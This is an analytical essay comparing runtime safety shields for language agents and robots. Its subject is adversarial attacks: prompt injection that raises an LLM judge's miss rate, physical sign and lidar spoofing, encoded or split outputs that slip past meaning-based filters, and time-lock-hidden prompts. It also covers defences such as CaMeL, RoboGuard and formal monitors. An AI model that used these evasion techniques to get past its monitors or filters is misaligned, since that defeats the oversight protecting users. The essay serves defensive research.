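An agent that rewords a blocked email can raise its labeller's error rate by accident, while an attacker raises it on purpose. Both language agents and robots face attackers, but language agents are easier to reach because any stranger can write an email that one will read, while few people can get in front of an aircraft's camera. Whether adversarial inputs break the comparison depends on whether anyone can limit an attacker's effect on the labeller in either case.

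### Why measured error rates do not cover attacks

Suppose the assistant's labeller misses 1 in 100 emails that contain personal data, and the designer measured this on ten thousand ordinary emails that nobody wrote to fool it. An attacker who finds one kind of message that the labeller misses can try to make the agent send that kind every time. The labeller may then miss almost every violation, although 1 in 100 is still the correct rate for ordinary email.

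Conformal calibration fails for the same reason. In the earlier example of a guard calibrated on 99 known violations, the threshold was the fifth-lowest score. An ordinary new violation is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it falls below the threshold at most 5% of the time. An attacker chooses an input because its score is low, so its rank is no longer random and exchangeability fails. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) states that the coverage guarantee is then invalid, and shows that changes too small to notice can cut coverage drastically.

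The interval shield has the same weakness. Its bound holds as long as every error rate stays within its range, but an attacker who makes TaxiNet misread one position every time raises the error rate for that position to 100 per cent.

The support-based shield is more robust because it uses only the list of readings that could occur in each state. Its guarantee therefore holds even if an attacker picks the most harmful listed reading at every step. So robotics already has a shield that withstands some attacks, although it was too cautious to be useful on the taxiway.

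### How much an attacker can add to the risk

Ray works out a bound for a limited attacker, who knows the judge's scoring rule and threshold and can alter what the judge sees. An attack budget limits how far the altered version may be from the original, for example by capping the number of words that the attacker can add to a tool's reply. The action, its effect and its correct label stay the same. Let η be the most that such an attacker can add to the probability that the judge misses a violation, taking the worst case over all thresholds. The bound then follows in four steps:

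1. The designer calibrates the guard on ordinary violations, so that for a run of H steps with a total risk of δ, it misses a violation with probability at most δ/H on average.
2. The attacker raises this probability to at most δ/H + η.
3. Harm at any one step requires the agent to propose a violation and the guard to miss it. Its probability is therefore at most δ/H + η, even if the agent proposes nothing but violations.
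4. The probability that at least one of H steps causes harm is at most the sum of the probabilities for each step, which is H × (δ/H + η) = δ + Hη.

The table applies this to a run of 10 steps with δ = 0.05. The last column gives the risk in an example where the bound is nearly exact. In this example, the agent proposes a violation at every step. The guard makes its mistakes independently and would miss one violation in 200 without the attack.

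| η | Bound, δ + Hη | Risk in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.068 |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 2.05, so no limit at all | 0.90 |

A designer who has proved an upper limit on η can allow for it by calibrating to a lower miss rate. If η is at most 0.002, calibrating each step to a miss rate of 0.003 instead of 0.005 brings the total risk back to 0.05. The designer then needs at least 333 known violations instead of 199, and the guard blocks more harmless actions. If η is 0.2, no calibration target is low enough to bring the total risk back to 0.05.

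The derivation does not depend on text. The judge could be a vision system, and the budget could be a limit on changes to the image. The same theorem therefore covers both cases, and by the test used here they differ in degree, provided that someone can put an upper bound on η for each.

An experiment by Ray suggests that η is large for many language-model judges. Ray added the same passage of 16 tokens (words or parts of words) to each judge's input for the 35 AgentDojo instructions that count as violations. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, 8 of the 11 judges then missed 7 to 21 more of the 35 violations, an increase of 0.2 to 0.6 in the miss rate. For the other three, the confidence intervals for the change included zero.

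Ray notes that the experiment measured only one alteration at one threshold, so the worst case may be much worse. A guard calibrated to a much lower threshold might lose less because it blocks more to begin with, so the result doesn't show that every calibrated guard fails. Still, η is the worst rise at any threshold, so a rise of 0.2 at one threshold is enough to make the bound useless for a ten-step run.

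The bound also assumes that the agent's violations resemble the ones in the calibration set, although it allows for an agent that proposes a violation at every step. An attacker can break this assumption without tampering with the judge's input, by steering the agent towards violations that the judge already tends to miss.

### Attacks on cameras and lidar

Robots' perception is open to attack. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered a real stop sign so that a classifier took it for a different sign. The classifier made the intended mistake in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. The researchers had built the classifier themselves and had full access to it.

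Two years later, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, attacked lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In about 75 per cent of attempts, they made the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, detect obstacles that did not exist. They also assumed full access to the model and showed the effects on driving, such as emergency braking, only in a simulator. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports a success rate of about 80 per cent for an attack that does not need such access.

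The best current evidence on commercially sold cars comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025. They reproduced three published attacks that hide traffic signs from a camera, made two versions of each, and tried them on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Some of the cars recognise stop signs, some recognise speed limits, and one recognises both. They tested each of the 30 resulting combinations of attack version, car and sign three times.

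The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers for attacks on models that the attacker had not seen.

The low average is only partly reassuring. An attack that failed in all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 70 per cent, and all the runs were at 5 miles per hour in good light. The two attacks that always worked on one car had succeeded in 18.9 and 46.1 per cent of cases in their original papers. Published success rates were therefore sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so an engineer could not use them to put an upper limit on η for a particular car.

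Wang and colleagues think the attacks failed partly because of how the cars store what they detect. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory for at least a minute after it had disappeared, and cleared it only when they passed its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the camera might detect it. If the camera has ten independent chances and the attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each, the sign stays hidden in only about 35 per cent of drives.

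The same design helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because the attack has to work only once. An attack with a 10 per cent chance of working on each attempt would succeed in 65 per cent of drives.

### What limits an attacker in the physical world

Access to the model made a large difference in these studies. The early attackers knew the model they were attacking, while those in the test of commercial cars did not and mostly failed. Secrecy is still a weak defence because a determined attacker could reverse-engineer the system, which is partly why Eykholt and colleagues and Cao and colleagues assumed full access.

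Physical attacks face limits that are harder to get around. As Eykholt and colleagues point out, an alteration to a road sign has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light, the attacker cannot control the background, and the alteration must be visible to a camera. The defender can also check whether sensor data are physically plausible. A solid object stops a laser pulse from reaching what lies behind it, and the false objects in the 2020 lidar study did not fit this pattern. Checking for it cut the attack's success rate from about 80 to 5.5 per cent.

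Extra sensors help when the attacker cannot spoof them all consistently. Zhang, Li and colleagues note in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) that an attacker can typically spoof only one vehicle's lidar at a time. Their method compares scans from neighbouring vehicles, and in simulation it correctly identified each type of attack.

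Sensors on the same vehicle offer less protection. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tested perception algorithms on recorded driving data and found that an attacker could make all of them detect nonexistent objects and miss real ones.

Having to be nearby also limits how many runs an attacker can reach. If attacks reach a share q of runs and always succeed, and the risk in the remaining runs is at most δ, then the overall risk is at most δ + q. If attackers reach one taxiing aircraft in a million, q adds little to this bound. But an email assistant reads messages from anyone who has its address, and a single web page can reach every agent that opens it, so the attacker largely controls q.

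This difference is large in practice, but it is a difference of degree. An assistant that reads only its own company's files could have a q as low as an aircraft's, and a delivery robot that drives past the same strangers every day could have a high q.

### Conformal prediction with a limit on the attacker

A designer who does not want to rely on attacks being rare can try to prove a limit on their effect. Robust conformal prediction does this for the sets of guesses that the conformal shield uses. The definition in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) requires the set to contain the truth with the chosen probability for every altered input within a distance ε of the original.

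Suppose, for example, that the ordinary set for the taxiway includes every position the network gives a probability of at least 10 per cent, and that this set contains the true position 95 per cent of the time. Suppose also that someone has proved that no alteration within distance ε can change any of these probabilities by more than 8 percentage points. The designer then lowers the cut-off from 10 to 2 per cent.

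If the ordinary set for the clean image contained the true position, that position had a probability of at least 10 per cent. Its probability in the altered image is still at least 2 per cent, so the new set contains it too. The new set therefore contains the true position at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever the attacker does within the allowed distance. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) gives this argument and describes it as common to almost all methods of one main type.

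The protection makes the sets larger, which increases over-blocking. If the network gives the five positions probabilities of 88, 6, 4, 1 and 1 per cent, the ordinary set contains one position and the robust set contains three.

Proving the limit of 8 points is the hard part. One approach averages the network's output over many copies of the image with random noise added, which stops the output from changing abruptly. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) credits this approach to Gendler and colleagues (2022) and says it tends to produce large prediction sets. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) instead uses algorithms that compute how far a given network's output can move. A third approach builds a network whose output can change only slowly as its input changes.

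Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, instead calibrate on images they attacked themselves. In their experiments, coverage changed steadily with the strength of the attack used in calibration. By choosing that strength well, they could keep coverage close to the target over a range of later attacks.

All of these methods need a distance that bounds what the attacker can actually do, and no change within that distance may alter the correct label. On the taxiway, the second condition always holds because the aircraft's position does not depend on what its camera shows.

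A robot's certificate covers only changes to the image that stay within a set limit. The size of a change is usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, so a small limit allows faint changes across the whole picture. A physical attacker can instead make large changes to a small part of it. The stop sign altered in 2017 looked like a sign with graffiti on it, and a certificate that covers only faint changes would not apply to it. The robot's certificate therefore also depends on an assumption about attackers that real attackers need not meet.

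### Does text have a distance that works?

The number of words an editor would have to change to turn one text into another is an easy distance to define, but it is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. "The patient in bed 4 has recovered" reveals much more if a name replaces "The patient in bed 4", while a completely reworded medical record can disclose exactly the same facts. A distance based on meaning would avoid this problem, but computing it would require a reliable judgement of what each text discloses. The guard uses a fallible judge because no such reliable judgement is available.

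Ray's definition avoids part of the problem because the attacker alters only what the judge sees, while the action and its label stay fixed. Whether an email contains personal data does not depend on a web page the agent read earlier, just as the aircraft's position does not depend on the camera. An attacker who can alter only the web page therefore cannot change the label.

The designer can also enforce the limit on the attacker by cutting every outside document to a fixed length before the judge sees it. A robot's engineer cannot impose a similar limit on a street. So for this kind of attack, text has a usable measure of distance, and the limit on the attacker may be more secure than it is for a robot.

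There is no proof that η is small within that limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁷⁵ passages of 16 tokens, far too many to test. A single passage of that length raised the miss rate by 0.2 or more for most of the judges, and real web pages are thousands of tokens long. The true η of such judges is probably large for budgets that let the assistant do its work.

Shielding is harder when the attacker controls the text that the judge has to label. If a prompt injection gets the assistant to put a customer's details in an email, the attacker can also influence how the email expresses them. There is no original email to measure changes against, so a fixed perturbation budget doesn't apply.

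By the test used here, a labeller that reads attacker-written text differs in kind from a camera whose attacker can make only faint changes to the image, because η has a proved limit for the camera but not for the text. A camera whose attacker can alter objects in the scene has no proved limit either. The difference therefore depends on whether η has a proved limit under attack, and robots and language agents can each have such a limit or lack one.

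### Shields that do not read the attacker's text

A designer can avoid estimating η by keeping the attacker's text away from the shield. Advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre tends to support this approach. In December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, because they only predict the next token of whatever text they receive.

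David C compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which data supplied by an outsider runs as a command. Engineers can prevent the database attack by making the database treat commands and data separately, but he thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in this way. He also warns that filters for known phrases fail because an attacker can rephrase without limit. He advises relying more on safeguards that contain no language model and that restrict what the system can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use of language models.

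The assistant's daily cap and revocation rule already fit this advice, because the shield checks both against stored records. As long as outsiders cannot write to those records, no email or web page can change what the shield reads, so η is zero.

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), extends this protection to the agent's plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as using one language model to write a plan from the user's request alone and another, without access to tools, to read untrusted material. A conventional program then carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks that data against a security policy before each tool call. If a planted instruction tries to change the recipient of an email, the program can block the call because the new address came from an untrusted source. The paper reports that CaMeL stopped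 nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance.

Computer scientists call the general technique information-flow control. It labels data by source, carries the labels through every computation, and checks them before the data leaves. The assistant's rule about personal data could become "nothing derived from the customer database goes to an unapproved recipient", which a program can check without judging what the email means. The new rule only approximates the original, because it would block some harmless messages and miss personal details that the user typed in. But an attacker could not get around it by rewording the email.

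*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, explains that untrusted data can determine which branch of a plan the system follows despite these guarantees. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay a supplier if the supplier's web page says the goods have shipped, and to send a reminder otherwise. The supplier can get paid by lying on the page, but it cannot make the assistant do anything outside the plan, such as pay someone else. The false statement misleads the agent as a false obstacle in lidar data misleads a car, and keeping instructions and data apart does not prevent this.

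*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python. Some Python features make programs hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information can flow.

### Keeping the attacker away from a robot's guard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a wheeled robot that plans with a language model. Its guard, RoboGuard, contains a second language model that receives only the designer's safety rules, a description of the robot and the robot's map of its surroundings, not the user's prompts. This second model writes formal constraints, such as a ban on entering the area where a person is standing. A conventional program checks every plan against the constraints and replaces any that breaks them.

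The researchers tested the guard in simulation with prompts designed to make the robot do harm, such as colliding with a person or blocking an emergency exit. Without the guard, the strongest prompts led to unsafe plans in 92.3 per cent of cases. With it, the figure was 2.3 per cent, and the robot still completed every safe task. The rate rose to 2.5 per cent when attackers could adapt their prompts to the guard, and to 5.2 per cent when they could also see the robot's map and the guard's constraints. On a physical robot with the guard, none of 35 harmful requests succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 10 per cent.

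The program provably enforces the constraints it receives, so the remaining failures came from constraints that the isolated model got wrong or left out. For example, the model sometimes had to recognise that a hammer could serve as a weapon. Without step-by-step reasoning, its failure rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent.

Isolating the guard protects it from the user's text but not from a corrupted map. Ravichandran and colleagues state that the guard needs an accurate map and that a severely compromised one would cause safety failures. An attacker who can deceive the robot's camera or lidar can therefore still influence the guard.

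### A shielded planner under injection

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tested such a shield while the agent was under attack. The simulated agent plans medical evacuations and handles casualty records. A trusted program turns every tool call into a structured event, and the shield tries each call on a copy of the simulated world before deciding whether to allow it. Most of the shield's rules concern locations, the order of events and timing.

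The planner was Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters. With an injected instruction and no shield, it reached a prohibited state in 6 of 12 runs (confidence interval 25 to 75 per cent). With the shield, it reached one in none of 12 runs (0 to 24 per cent). Without an injection, the planner reached the prohibited state once in 12 runs unshielded and never with the shield. However, the shield also interfered with the planner, and did so more when it was needed less, refusing an average of 2.4 calls per run under attack and 4.6 per run without one.

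With so few runs and one small model, the experiment shows only that such a shield can work on a language model's real tool calls. The defects that Kekatos and colleagues found in their own system are at least as informative. Three tools could put a casualty record in a new location without passing the location check, so an attacker could use them to reach the forbidden result. The agent could also issue itself the authority that a rule required. The researchers fixed the first defect by sending every such tool through the check, and the second by recording who issued each authority.

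Neither defect involved a misread input, and a robot's shield would have the same problem if some motor command bypassed it. To be secure against planted text, a shield that reads only structured data must cover every tool that can cause the harm and check only facts the agent cannot write.

One part of the shield does read free text, searching for phrases from a fixed list to detect personal details in a summary or ammunition in a cargo manifest. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can defeat it by paraphrasing. In the attacks they designed, only this check caught a summary that claimed to be free of identifying details but still contained some.

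## Can a shield cover actions whose meaning is unbounded?

Unlimited rewording raises two separate problems for a shield. A language agent may have infinitely many actions to choose from, and the effect of an action may depend on what it means to the person who receives it. People who see a difference in kind often treat both as a matter of numbers, because a robot has a few commands while a language agent can write anything.

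Robots also choose from infinitely many actions. For example, a wheeled robot that sets its own acceleration can choose any value within its limits. Engineers can handle this because a command consists of only two or three numbers, and similar commands have similar effects. If two accelerations differ by 0.01 metres per second squared, the robot's positions after one second differ by 5 millimetres. An engineer can therefore check a grid of commands and leave a small margin for those in between.

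The arguments of a tool call often have no such distance. Two account numbers that differ in a couple of digits can belong to strangers. A program can still look up an account number in a list or compare an amount with a limit without a distance, but it needs a way to sort infinitely many values into finitely many cases.

### Sorting infinite values into a few cases

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, by Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, shows how to do this for a large class of rules. Earlier shields used temporal logic over yes-or-no facts. In this paper, the rules can also contain conditions from a theory, which here means a logic for a particular type of value, such as whole numbers with addition and comparison.

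In the running example, the environment picks a whole number x at each step and the agent answers with a whole number y. If x is below 10, y in the next step must be above 9. If x is 10 or more, y in the same step must not be larger than x.

Only three comparisons matter: whether x is below 10, whether y is above 9, and whether y is at most x. The method groups values of x that leave the agent the same combinations of true and false to choose from. The result is three cases: x is 10 or more, x is exactly 9, or x is 8 or less. The value 9 is separate because an agent facing 8 can answer with 9, which is larger than x but not above 9, while an agent facing 9 has no such answer. With only three cases, a standard procedure for finite games can compute the shield.

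Suppose the environment plays 5 and then 10, and the agent answers the 10 with 11. The first rule requires a number above 9 and the second requires a number no larger than 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10. If several values are safe, the designer can have the shield choose the one closest to the agent's proposal. On 13 test specifications, computing the final output took about 0.16 milliseconds on average.

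The method works for any theory in which a program can always decide statements of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, this condition holds". Whole-number arithmetic with addition and comparison is one such theory. Rodríguez and colleagues had neural controllers in mind, such as those in robots, but this type of shield could also check the amount in a transfer. But it compares only values from a single step, so another program would have to supply a running total.

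### Which rules a shield can enforce exactly

Ray studies shields that keep such totals themselves. A shield in this model has a finite set of modes, a fixed number of slots that each store a value, and a separate counter for every recipient it encounters. It decides on each call before the call takes effect. It may also use a fixed list of yes-or-no facts from outside. For the first theorem, Ray assumes these facts are always correct.

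The theorem identifies the rules that such a shield can enforce exactly, meaning that it stops every breach and never changes a compliant run. For a rule to qualify, every breach must happen at a definite step and be impossible for the agent to undo afterwards, and the shield must have enough memory to recognise that step.

The first condition matters because tool calls are often irreversible. For example, a shield might have to enforce the rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation". When the agent proposes a payment, the shield can't determine whether a confirmation will come. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have arrived. If it allows the payment and no confirmation arrives, it can't get the money back. A monitor that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule, but some actions can't be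 delayed. A designer can often avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation before the payment.

The theorem sets no limit on how many values an argument can take. It applies to the assistant's three rules as follows:

| Rule | What the shield stores | What it needs from outside | Exact enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cap on transfers | A total for each recipient and day | A clock that the agent cannot alter | Yes |
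| Nothing sent after revocation | One flag | A clear signal that the user has revoked access | Yes |
| No personal data to unapproved recipients | The approved list | A verdict on the body of each email | Only if every verdict is correct |

Suppose the cap is £1,000 per supplier per day and the assistant has sent a supplier £600 on Monday. If it proposes another £500 that day, the shield blocks the call because the total would be £1,100. On Tuesday the shield starts a new counter, so it never has to reset one. The revocation rule is just as simple if the user revokes access by pressing a button. If the user instead types "maybe leave my inbox alone for a while", something has to decide whether that counts as revoking access, so the shield again depends on a judgement of meaning.

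For the personal-data rule, the shield needs only one yes-or-no answer per email, however many emails are possible. The only difficulty is getting that answer right. A designer who insists on exact enforcement can choose a stricter rule, such as no email to anyone off the list. This stops every breach but also blocks every harmless email to a new contact.

Enforcing a rule exactly does not make it a good rule. The cap limits transfers to each recipient, so it wouldn't stop the assistant from sending £1,000 to each of ten accounts that belong to the same person.

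### Checking the rules themselves

Before using a set of rules, a designer may also want to check whether they can ever block anything, because a rule with a mistake in it may never apply. Ray proves that no program can do this check for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so a designer could write rules that block an action only if a given program halts, and no general method can decide which programs halt.

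This result limits analysis in advance but not enforcement, because a shield with such rules only has to update its counters and check each action when it arrives. It also doesn't distinguish language agents from robots, since the proof uses no text or other data and applies equally to a robot whose rules use two such counters.

Ray also describes a class of rules that a program can always check. Their counters only go up, and each condition compares a fixed number with one counter, or with that counter plus the amount in the current call. Two shortcuts make the check possible. Once a total has passed the cap, its exact size no longer matters, so for a cap of £1,000 in whole pounds a counter needs only 1,002 values: 0 to 1,000, and "over". Recipients also don't affect one another, so the program only has to examine one imaginary recipient, which could trigger the rule if any recipient could.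 The assistant's cap and revocation rules belong to this class, as do rate limits and rules that require a login before access.

### Why filtering by meaning fails in the worst case

The personal-data rule needs a filter that judges what a text means. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no such filter can be reliable. They were writing about chatbots, but their arguments also apply to an assistant's emails. Each argument rests on different assumptions.

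Their first argument concerns text that contains a program. Rice's theorem states that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. No filter can therefore always tell whether a piece of code is malware. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real computers. They add that detecting viruses is hard in practice anyway, particularly when a virus's author is trying to avoid detection.

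Their second argument works for text of limited length. An email with every letter shifted three places along the alphabet looks like gibberish, but a recipient who knows the code can read it. Any harmless sentence could also have a harmful meaning that sender and recipient have agreed on, so "The picnic is on Friday" could mean that a particular customer has cancer. Suppose the model can apply any code the user describes, and the filter has only the output and no information about which codes the recipient can undo. Glukhov and colleagues prove that a consistent filter must then forbid every output or none.

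They point out that models of the time often made mistakes when applying codes, though access to a code interpreter could fix this. They add that the strict result doesn't cover a filter that also reads the input, where it might find the request for a code.

This argument is right that an email differs from a movement. A car's collision with a pedestrian doesn't depend on what the pedestrian knows, but whether the picnic email discloses a diagnosis depends on what the recipient knows, which the shield's safety model doesn't record. This matters a great deal for prompt injection, because the attacker can choose both the code and the recipient, but little for accidental disclosures, because ordinary recipients have no secret code.

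### Harmless pieces that combine into harm

A third argument by Glukhov and colleagues applies to every filter that judges outputs one at a time, including those that only search for fixed patterns. A user who wants a program that steals passwords can ask, in separate conversations, for three things that each have an innocent use: an email asking someone to open an attachment, a function that records keystrokes in a file, and a function that sends a file to a server.

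In the extreme case, the filter permits only two outputs. The user lets one stand for 0 and the other for 1, asks the model to turn a forbidden text into bits, and requests one bit per conversation. A text of 1,000 characters at eight bits each takes 8,000 requests.

The attack works only if the user knows how the pieces fit together and the filter doesn't connect the conversations. The extreme version also requires a model that accepts strange instructions about encoding. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks aren't always practical, and think the risk has to be assessed case by case.

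A shield on tool calls is better placed than a chatbot's filter to catch harm split into steps that look harmless, because it can remember the calls it has already allowed. Ten transfers of £150 to one recipient breach the daily cap just as one transfer of £1,500 does. Disclosures are harder to add up than amounts. One email might give a patient's initials and ward, and another might discuss the diagnosis of "J.M. on ward 6", which together could identify the patient.

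A designer can instead limit how much information gets out, regardless of what it means. Suppose the assistant may send unapproved recipients only one of four standard messages, at most five times a day in total. Each choice among four messages carries two bits, so an attacker can learn about ten bits a day, roughly two letters of the alphabet, leaving aside anything the timing reveals. This limit holds whatever code the attacker uses, but the assistant can no longer write to unapproved recipients in its own words. Glukhov and colleagues say the strictest restrictions of this type would turn the model into a large lookup table.

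### Harder results, and what they leave open

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to show that some codes would escape any filter with limited computing time. Their result is a reply to any critics of the 2023 arguments who hope that a better filter would catch most codes in practice.

Ball and colleagues' main result concerns filters on prompts and relies on time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that anyone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open. When a language model is used to write an ordinary prompt, random numbers determine which of the likely words comes next. The attacker replaces those numbers with the bits of a puzzle, so the prompt reads like any other. A specially built model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction hidden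 inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues assume that the filter is faster because a filter as powerful as the model could replace it.

A second result limits what output filters can do. For every language model, there is another that takes about as long to run and whose outputs are harmful by some standard. No efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the first model's, even if the filter has more computing time than the models. In this set-up, the filter has no direct access to the standard, and neither does anyone else.

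These theorems prove that such models can exist, but not that any model in use resembles them. Ball and colleagues accept that their model behaves in a contrived way, and that two further results require it to cooperate with the attacker. They reply that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses before. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed an unlikely special case.

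Even if such a model were in use, the theorem about prompts would not affect the assistant's first two exact rules in the table above. If a hidden instruction tells the assistant to transfer £5,000, the shield blocks the transfer because it exceeds the cap, without having to find the instruction. The theorem about outputs does affect the personal-data rule, because the shield would have to recognise harm in the text itself.

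The impossibility results also concern filters that must never be wrong, or that must resist a deliberately hidden message. The interval theorem for the taxiway allows a labeller to make mistakes, as long as its error rates stay within a known range. A labeller can still have a measurable error rate on a company's ordinary email when its problem is undecidable. By the test used here, undecidability alone therefore doesn't create a difference in kind. It rules out an absolute guarantee, but the aircraft can't have one either, because it relies on a camera.

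### Code as an action

Some tools take a program as their argument, so a single tool call can do anything a program can. Suppose an agent proposes to run a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If the program finds one, it emails the customer database to a stranger. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so nobody can say whether the program would ever send the email.

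A shield can still prevent the harm without answering the mathematical question. It runs the program in a sandbox, a closed environment that checks every file access and network connection before allowing it. The search can run as long as the operator likes, and the shield blocks the email if the program ever tries to send it.

The sandbox checks each action as a program attempts it, without needing a prediction of everything the program might do. Ray's results are similar in that no program can analyse every set of rules in advance, but a shield can apply any of them step by step. There are also only a few types of effect, such as writing a file or opening a connection, so the shield is again dealing with structured actions, as in Baheri and Wei's simulated file system.

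Blocking effects has its own problems. A program that the shield stops halfway may have renamed only 400 of 1,000 files. The check also covers only the routes that pass through it, so a flaw in the sandbox would matter as much as the unchecked tools did in the simulated evacuation planner. And a program that is allowed to publish a web page can put a medical record on it, so the shield would again have to judge what a text means.

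Glukhov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their impossibility results. They recommend treating harmful output as a computer security problem and using access controls, which limit what untrusted users and inputs can reach. Filters based on meaning can supplement these controls.

### How much misbehaviour formal rules catch

If designers use only rules that a program can check exactly, they need to know how much harm those rules miss. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this on recordings of agents from existing benchmarks. They wrote five general rules in a temporal logic that can refer to data and time. Each rule requires approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device's settings. They checked the recordings from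 one benchmark, STAC, with an existing monitoring program called MonPoly, and the other recordings with their own program.

The table shows how often the rules flagged a run. The AgentDojo recordings come from GPT-4o without a defence. STAC tests the problem of harmless pieces, using attacks whose calls look ordinary one by one but end in a harmful step. R-Judge contains records from many settings that its creators labelled safe or unsafe.

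| Rules | Recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | AgentDojo | 70.1% of 1,931 | 29.3% of 123 |
| All five | STAC | 71.8% of 483 | No harmless runs included |
| All five | R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |
| Payments only | AgentDojo, banking | 79.2% of 576 | 44.0% of 25 |
| Payments to unknown payees | AgentDojo, banking | 70.0% of 576 | 24.0% of 25 |
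| Emails only | AgentDojo, office work | 42.5% of 518 | 15.2% of 46 |
| Emails to unknown recipients | AgentDojo, office work | 39.2% of 518 | 10.9% of 46 |

The 70 per cent figure for AgentDojo is less informative about temporal logic than it seems. AgentDojo's users give one instruction at the start and nothing afterwards, so no recording contains an approval. The rules therefore flagged every action of a risky type, and Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of keywords would have given the same result. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves moving money, the five rules flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of harmless runs.

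The refined rules use the history of the run, so the payment rule no longer flags a transfer if the payee has already appeared in the account's records. It catches somewhat fewer attacks but flags about half as many harmless runs. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, so the confidence interval for the lower false-alarm rate is wide, from 11.5 to 43.4 per cent. Kekatos and colleagues therefore also pooled the 700 harmless banking runs of all the models in AgentDojo. The refinement removed 75 false alarms from these runs, and by construction it can't add any.

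An attacker could then target the history. When the researchers planted one line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker's account, the refined payment rule missed 94 per cent of the runs it had previously caught. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent itself had made. The planted line then had no effect, and detection of ordinary attacks was unchanged. The fix would fail against an attacker who controlled the tool that answers the lookup.

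The misses have two main causes. In STAC, 136 attack chains ended in an action outside the five types, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar, and a designer can add rules for these. In R-Judge, most of the harm came from what the agent said, such as misinformation, unsafe advice or private details, which no rule about the order of calls can detect. The low figure for R-Judge is the best estimate here of how little formal rules help when the harm comes from what the agent says.

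The study replayed recordings, so it doesn't show how agents would react to being blocked or how many tasks the rules would stop them from completing. It may also understate what such rules can do. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recordings from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which the agent has to ask for confirmation. In 52.5 per cent of them, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. The rules could use those approvals to tell permitted actions from others, but τ-bench contains no attacks on which to test them.

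### Robots that must respect the meaning of an instruction

Robots also have to follow rules that depend on meaning. A person may tell a robot arm not to carry water over a laptop, and the laws of motion don't distinguish a laptop from a tray. Supporters of the degree view can cite robots that already obey such instructions as evidence that a shield can cover an action even when the rule depends on meaning.

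In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) built a filter for a wheeled robot that receives safety instructions in ordinary language. When someone says "be quiet around the bed", a language model fills in five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a distance to keep, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. Image-recognition models then find the bed in the camera picture, and depth measurements place it on the robot's map.

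From then on, the filter uses only positions and speeds. Before each movement, it simulates possible futures and estimates the largest safety margin the robot could still keep. In the simpler version, if the planned movement leaves a margin above 0.25 metres, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the safest movement it has found.

Feng and colleagues tested the robot in simulated homes and gardens, with five runs for each instruction. The comparison filter accounted only for physical obstacles.

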